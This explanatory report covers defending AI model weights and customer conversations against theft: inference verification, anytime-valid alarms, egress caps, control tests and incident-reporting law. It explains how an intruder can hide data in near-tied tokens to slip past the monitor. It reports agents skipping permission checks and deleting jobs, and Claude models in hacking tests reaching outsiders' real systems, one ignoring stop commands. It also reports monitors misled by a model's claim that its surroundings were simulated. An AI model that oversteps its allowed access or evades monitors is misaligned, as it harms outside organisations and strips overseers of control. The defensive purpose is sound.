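For each token, a model calculates probabilities, and the software picks one token using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have chosen. This makes it possible to detect an intruder who hides data in the output by changing tokens, because the changed tokens differ from the expected ones.

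The design by Rinberg and colleagues works as follows:

1. A machine between the inference server and the customers records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
2. An isolated verification server, with a trusted copy of the model, picks some of the answers at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. This uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer one token at a time.
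4. It calculates how plausible each token was, given the seed, and the security team investigates serious discrepancies.

The match is never perfect, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and a tiny difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times, and the model continued in more than one way at about 5 percent of the points in its answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on a server they controlled, the figure was 0.2 percent. An intruder can hide data among these differences.

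Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information any attack could hide, rather than staging attacks and counting how many they caught. If the verification server would accept *k* different tokens at some position, an intruder can send at most log₂ *k* bits there. That is zero bits if only one token is acceptable, one bit if two are, and three bits if eight are. Adding the limits for all positions gives an upper limit on the total, whatever method the intruder uses.

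A test on 500 prompts from real chats covered four open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most an intruder could send past the check was below 0.5 percent of what they could send without it, or about 0.08 bits per token. A theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long. If the weights fill a terabyte and the service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing them would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

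The provider can recheck a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those answers, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper gives their rate as 1 percent of tokens in its abstract but 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. If the errors were independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate. Rinberg and colleagues let each provider decide how many flags should trigger an alarm.

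### An alarm that can run indefinitely

A provider that checks answers for months needs to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr developed a way to do this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026).

The monitor looks for answers in which the server chose the wrong token even though the choice wasn't close. It first estimates how often this happens on an honest server. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each suspicious answer and falls after each normal one.

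Suppose 10 percent of honest answers look suspicious. The monitor might multiply the score by 2.8 after a suspicious answer and by 0.8 after any other. On an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If an intruder makes half the answers suspicious, the score more than doubles every two answers and passes 200 after about 13.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. Since the score on an honest server never averages more than 1, it has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, no matter how long the monitor runs. Allowing for a bad estimate of the honest rate adds another 0.5 percent, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as close.

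Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on four models, using 1,000 sequences of 250 answers per setting. The alarm went off in every attack by an intruder who couldn't see the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never on an honest sequence. They also tried treating a single dangerous token under Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 rule as an alarm, a use Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed. That alarm went off on at least 98 percent of honest sequences and never on this attack, which shows that flagging individual tokens isn't enough.

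An intruder who knows the seed can confine the changes to near-ties, where innocent rounding errors also occur. The monitor was much less reliable against this attack:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |
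| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |

The 0.03 bits per token in the earlier calculation comes from the Qwen3-30B-A3B row. The 250 answers behind that figure contain about 70,000 tokens, enough to hide some 265 bytes. The test therefore shows that a key could leak, but not that an intruder could keep up this rate for 267 days.

With more data from honest servers, the monitor might catch slower leaks. It estimated how often honest servers produce each kind of mismatch from only 125 answers per model. Even if a kind of mismatch never appeared in those answers, the method has to allow for it in up to about 6 percent of honest answers, and an intruder can stay below that rate. With 12,500 answers, the allowance would fall to about 0.06 percent. The extra data would help less with mismatches that honest servers often produce.

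The false-alarm guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or the provider changes its hardware or software, the provider may need to estimate the honest rates again. It must do this when it is sure the server is clean, because otherwise the monitor would treat any existing leak as normal.

Both teams used open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters on servers they controlled. The attacks in the October test also require the accomplice to see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Without them, the tested method doesn't work, though an intruder could use a slower one that needs only the text.

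### Capping the outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or network in a given time, and it works even if every detector fails. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a preliminary egress limit for the secure environments that hold its model weights. It described the limit as particularly suited to protecting weights, whereas many of its other measures follow common practice at security-conscious organisations.

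A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A trillion tokens is about four terabytes of plain text, so a service that writes that many a day needs a daily cap of at least four terabytes. An intruder who used the whole allowance could remove one terabyte in six hours, but customers would receive no answers during that time, and the provider would surely notice. If the allowance is split equally among 100 sites, an intruder at a single site would need 25 days to remove the same amount.

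The provider can lower the cap by compressing its answers before they leave the protected network. Ordinary compression reduces text to about a third of its size. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced answers to about 3 percent by having a model rewrite them more concisely and then encoding the result with a language model. In the example, this would cut four terabytes a day to 120 gigabytes, and an attacker using the full cap would need more than eight days to steal a terabyte.

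Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected network drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside answers the questions, and the small one revises its draft. Depending on the test, this let Claude Haiku solve between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and Claude Opus had solved. But Haiku did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from reconsidering its draft. Customers who pay for the large model would still get many of the small model's mistakes.

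In their draft standard for the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data, because an intruder who controls the software might switch off a software limit. They would base the cap on the size of the model and use less of the allowance by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the servers. This approach would suit the internal research systems that the standard mainly covers. Public services can't set such a tight cap because they have to send far more data.

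### Closing the easier exits

A slow leak through the answers matters only if a thief can't simply copy the file. Several ordinary controls make that harder.

Operators can set a server to run only programs on an approved list, which prevents an intruder from installing a copying tool. The list protects less if it includes a program that can run almost any command, such as an AI agent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start others that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. No monitoring covered these agents, and Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped agents from skipping the checks.

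The provider should keep few copies of the weights, because every copy on a test machine or in a backup gives a thief another target. Encrypting the backups helps, but a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key, which is small enough to hide in a few dozen long answers from the model. The provider should therefore keep the keys away from both the backups and the inference servers.

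*Two-person release.* Exporting the weights should require approval from two people. This works well for deliberate copies, but it isn't practical for two people to approve loading the model each time an inference server restarts at night. The provider can use attestation to automate that approval.

Anthropic reports using egress limits, approved-software lists and two-person approval in 2026. Its August list also includes hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and restrictions on where it stores data in the cloud, but no limit on the number of copies. Other developers may use the same controls without publicising them.

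These controls will probably remain important because disconnecting the servers is difficult even for internal work. In May 2026, Anthropic said that after initial discussions it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It still planned to complete the first phase of its research on them, but it moved the target date from May to September to free resources for another of its goals.

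### Attackers these controls don't stop

None of this stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A terabyte disk fits in a pocket, and network limits don't apply to it. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Claude's weights sit in cloud companies' data centres, where Anthropic can hardly verify who has physical access. The concern is reasonable. A technician with physical access can't necessarily read encrypted weights, but researchers have used cheap equipment to defeat the memory encryption in commercial processors.

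Inference verification also fails if the intruder controls the verification server, can alter the log or can predict which answers the server will check. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, but it is easier to protect because it needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it a very low egress limit and running it on hardware with a trusted execution environment. A provider could also use several verification servers, each run by a separate team, so that an intruder would have to compromise every server.

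An intruder who wants only a small secret gains little from stealing the weights and may not need them, since inference servers also hold customers' conversations in memory. The highest price the law firm's client will pay could fit in 32 bits, which would take about 1,100 tokens to hide at 0.03 bits per token. A page of the health ministry's pandemic plan is about 24,000 bits of plain text. Strong compression might reduce that to 2,400 bits, which would take about 80,000 tokens to hide at the same rate.

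A provider can guard against such thefts by keeping keys in separate hardware that uses them without revealing them, replacing the keys often, and clearing each conversation from memory as soon as possible. But an intruder who controls the server can still read the conversation being processed and leak the few facts that matter.

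## Testing the controls and responding to a leak across borders

McKinsey's scanners and hired testers missed the flaw in Lilli for more than two years. A control can therefore pass a review and still not work. An operator can find out whether a control works by trying to defeat it, and should decide beforehand what would count as failure, because people easily explain away a bad result after seeing it.

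### A test for each control

| Control | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on stored records | Plant false records, such as an invented patient, and have a tester open one | No alarm within an hour |
| Access limits | Use an ordinary employee's login to try to open an invented customer's conversations | Any conversation opens, or the attempt leaves no trace in the log |
| Attestation | Offer the customer's software a server with altered code, an old attestation, and a genuine chip that the provider doesn't own | The software sends data to any of them |
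| Handling of legal orders | Send the legal team a mock warrant, a mock foreign order and a forged emergency request | Staff release data without checking the sender, hand over more than the order covers, or miss the deadline for objecting |
| Deletion | Look for a planted conversation in live systems and backups after its deletion date | A readable copy remains |
| Limits on connected tools | Hide an instruction in a test document that tells the assistant to open a harmless web address | The address receives a visit |
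| Egress limit | Try to send out a huge file of random numbers from a server set up like those that hold the weights | More data leaves than the cap allows |
| All of these together | Hire outsiders to attack the system | They reach protected records, or go unnoticed for longer than the agreed time |

Planted records work best against a thief who takes many records. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 100,000 stored conversations are false. A thief who copies 5,000 at random has a 99 percent chance of taking at least one false record, but a snoop who opens only ten has a 1 percent chance. The hospital can raise that chance by inventing patients a snoop would look up, such as a politician.

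The access test should use a copy of a real employee's account, because someone who has changed jobs may still have permissions from earlier ones. A fresh test account would have only the permissions intended for the current job.

Criminals already use forged orders. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who posed as police responding to an emergency. A legal team passes this part of the test if it calls the police force back on a number it has looked up itself.

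### Attack exercises with AI agents

AI agents have made outside attacks cheap enough to repeat often. CodeWall's agent got into Lilli in two hours for $20 in model fees, and Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. At $20 a run, a weekly attack would cost about $1,000 a year in fees, though people still have to build the agent, check its findings and fix the flaws. If a flaw appears at a random time, a yearly test leaves it open for six months on average and a weekly test for three and a half days, assuming the test can find it.

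An agent may also attack the wrong target. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models taking hacking tests gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders. According to Anthropic, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and none of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. Muncaster reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) that one model repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but the stop command didn't work. Anyone who uses agents for an exercise should list the permitted systems, check the boundary before starting, watch the run live, and make sure both staff and the agent can end it.

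### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found these incidents by searching transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

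A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while staff were gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first search to save time, and the agent never examined a whole set of relevant transcripts, which included the January incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

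Finding four known incidents is weak evidence that a search would find unknown ones. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Planting 300 invented incidents would be a much better test. If the search found every one, its miss rate would be below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, at least for incidents like the planted ones.

The reviewer can also be misled by what it reads. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Monitors that block dangerous actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

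Operators should log network connections at the edge of the network, where the record doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did or on what engineers believe the settings are. They also need a list of every system that produces logs, and an independent count to check the logs against. If the cloud company has billed for 1,000 test runs and the archive holds 940, someone should look for the 60 missing records.

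How long a provider should keep logs depends on what they contain. A 30-day deletion rule would have erased the January transcript long before August. Test transcripts seldom contain customers' conversations, so a provider can keep them for years. It can delete the text of customers' records early and keep a short log of who opened which record and when.

Outsiders will always hold some of the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside researchers pieced together about 18,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted on a little-known German wiki, according to Muncaster. A provider needs a public address for such reports and someone to read them.

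### The first days of a response

Staff should first contain the leak by closing the route the intruder used. They should disconnect an affected server from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence that disappears when the power goes off.

After closing the intruder's route, responders replace every credential the intruder could have read, beginning with those that can create others. If they replace the credentials first, the intruder may read the new ones too. They must also end open sessions, because a session can stay active after the password that started it is changed.

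Routine deletion can destroy evidence, so the operator should pause it for the affected records. The operator should also copy the logs to an account that the intruder can't reach and store a cryptographic hash of each copy, so it can show later that nobody has altered them. Under zero data retention, it may be harder to work out what an intruder read.

The operator has to note several facts about each account to establish which countries are affected, because different laws depend on different facts. The GDPR covers the Frankfurt hospital's records even if the server was in Virginia. New York's law on advanced AI depends on whether a company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state. Network addresses are a poor guide to location, as they are in checks on new customers.

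The operator can then notify those affected, and it shouldn't wait for a complete explanation. In July, Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday, notified the affected organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday. The operator should label any guesses in an early account. In its account, Anthropic said the models had believed they were in a simulation, but in September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims.

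### Reporting duties side by side

Under European law, the duties that follow a leak depend on whether it puts people at risk, while under the American state laws on advanced AI they depend mostly on whether someone has already been hurt.

Under the GDPR, the main duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For patients' records, the controller is the hospital. The AI provider is usually a processor, which must tell the hospital about a leak "without undue delay".

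The EU's AI Act adds a duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. In the voluntary code of practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for meeting this duty, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A leak through a hijacked assistant clearly involves the model, but an ordinary theft from a database of chats may not. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that a different article of the Act covers high-risk AI systems.

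The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of a "critical safety incident". Theft of model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. A provider could leak every conversation it holds without having to report it under these three laws, though state data breach laws might still apply.

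| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
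| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | 5 days | Same as above |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a death; other serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 and 15 days respectively | Same as above |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
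| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
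| Illinois audit, from 1 January 2028 | Every year, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publication within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report | The public, with copies to the same two offices |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require a report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours, so a company should check which deadline is in force.

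Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other transparency rules. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, but the law doesn't mention customers' conversations or set a level of protection, so a developer that promises only modest protection could pass. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. An auditor who sees unredacted documents could leak them, so the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying.

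Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticize the narrow definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that none of the three state laws clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm and the fourth is hard to prove. They want the theft of model weights to count as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. That seems right, because authorities can do more about a theft before someone uses the model. Urgent paperwork can distract the people fixing the problem, so they suggest sending a short notice first and the details later.

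Other reporting duties may apply. American listed companies have four business days to tell investors about a material incident, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes. In China, providers that detect illegal content or misuse of a model must "promptly" inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

### One leak on a timeline

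Suppose an American provider has signed the EU code and is large enough to be covered by all three state laws. On a Monday in March 2027, an alarm shows that someone has opened the record of an invented patient.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March, 09:00 | The alarm sounds, and the provider disables a stolen account | Investigate |
| Mon 1 March, 17:00 | The provider confirms that an intruder read the Frankfurt hospital's conversations, and tells the hospital | The hospital's 72 hours begin |
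| Wed 3 March | The provider finds that the intruder also copied the model's weights | The code's five days begin; the state laws require nothing yet |
| Thu 4 March, 17:00 | | Hospital's report to its data protection authority due |
| Mon 8 March | | Provider's first report to the AI Office due |
| Mon 5 April | The investigation continues | Update to the AI Office due, four weeks after the first report |
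| Tue 20 April, 12:00 | The provider learns that criminals used the stolen model in an attack that injured patients at a clinic, and that more are in danger | The state deadlines begin |
| Wed 21 April, 12:00 | | Warning to the police or another suitable authority due |
| Fri 23 April, 12:00 | | Reports to New York and Illinois due |
| Wed 5 May | | Report to California due; report to the AI Office on the injuries due |

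The hospital must also tell its patients without undue delay, because leaked health records are likely to put them at high risk. It would not normally have to tell them if the intruder had obtained only encrypted files without the key. The provider must send the AI Office a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The European authorities would learn of the stolen weights more than six weeks before the provider had to tell the American states. The provider is free to call the FBI on the first day, and would be wise to. The hospital's position depends on how quickly the provider notifies it, so its contract should replace "without undue delay" with a number of hours.

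### When duties conflict

Suppose the FBI asks the provider on 2 March to keep the break-in quiet while agents trace the intruder. The request doesn't suspend European law. The hospital can still report to its data protection authority, which doesn't normally publish such reports. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the hospital may delay telling the patients if law enforcement advises it and the delay is justified. American rules similarly let a company delay telling investors if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

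A warrant with a secrecy order, like the one the Boston prosecutors obtained, is harder to reconcile with European law, because the provider can't warn the hospital without risking contempt. The EU's standard contract for sending personal data abroad requires the recipient to report such a warrant or, if the law forbids that, to use its best efforts to get the ban lifted. These secrecy orders usually cover the existence of the warrant, so they wouldn't normally stop a provider from reporting a break-in it discovered itself.

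Federal secrecy requirements can also override a state's reporting rule. California's act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so such a contract could keep the developer from reporting an incident on a classified system to the Office of Emergency Services.

The reports can also carry information abroad. All three states exempt them from public-records requests, but California may pass them to the federal government, and New York to other government bodies. If the provider named the Frankfurt hospital in its report to Sacramento, the name could reach Washington. The provider can leave the name out, because the states require little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and the EU to share more of what they learn, which the AI Act permits under confidentiality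 agreements. Governments could exchange details of the flaw and the attacker's methods without naming customers.

Fear of punishment may also keep companies from reporting. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by lawyers at act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

An operator can find many of these problems in a drill. It can set off a planted record on a Friday evening, let the security and legal teams respond as if the leak were real, and time them until every notice is ready to send. The teams can write the AI Office's notice on the template the Commission published in November 2025 (MLex, 2025). The drill fails if a notice misses its deadline, if two teams give different accounts of the leak, or if nobody can say which countries' users it affected.
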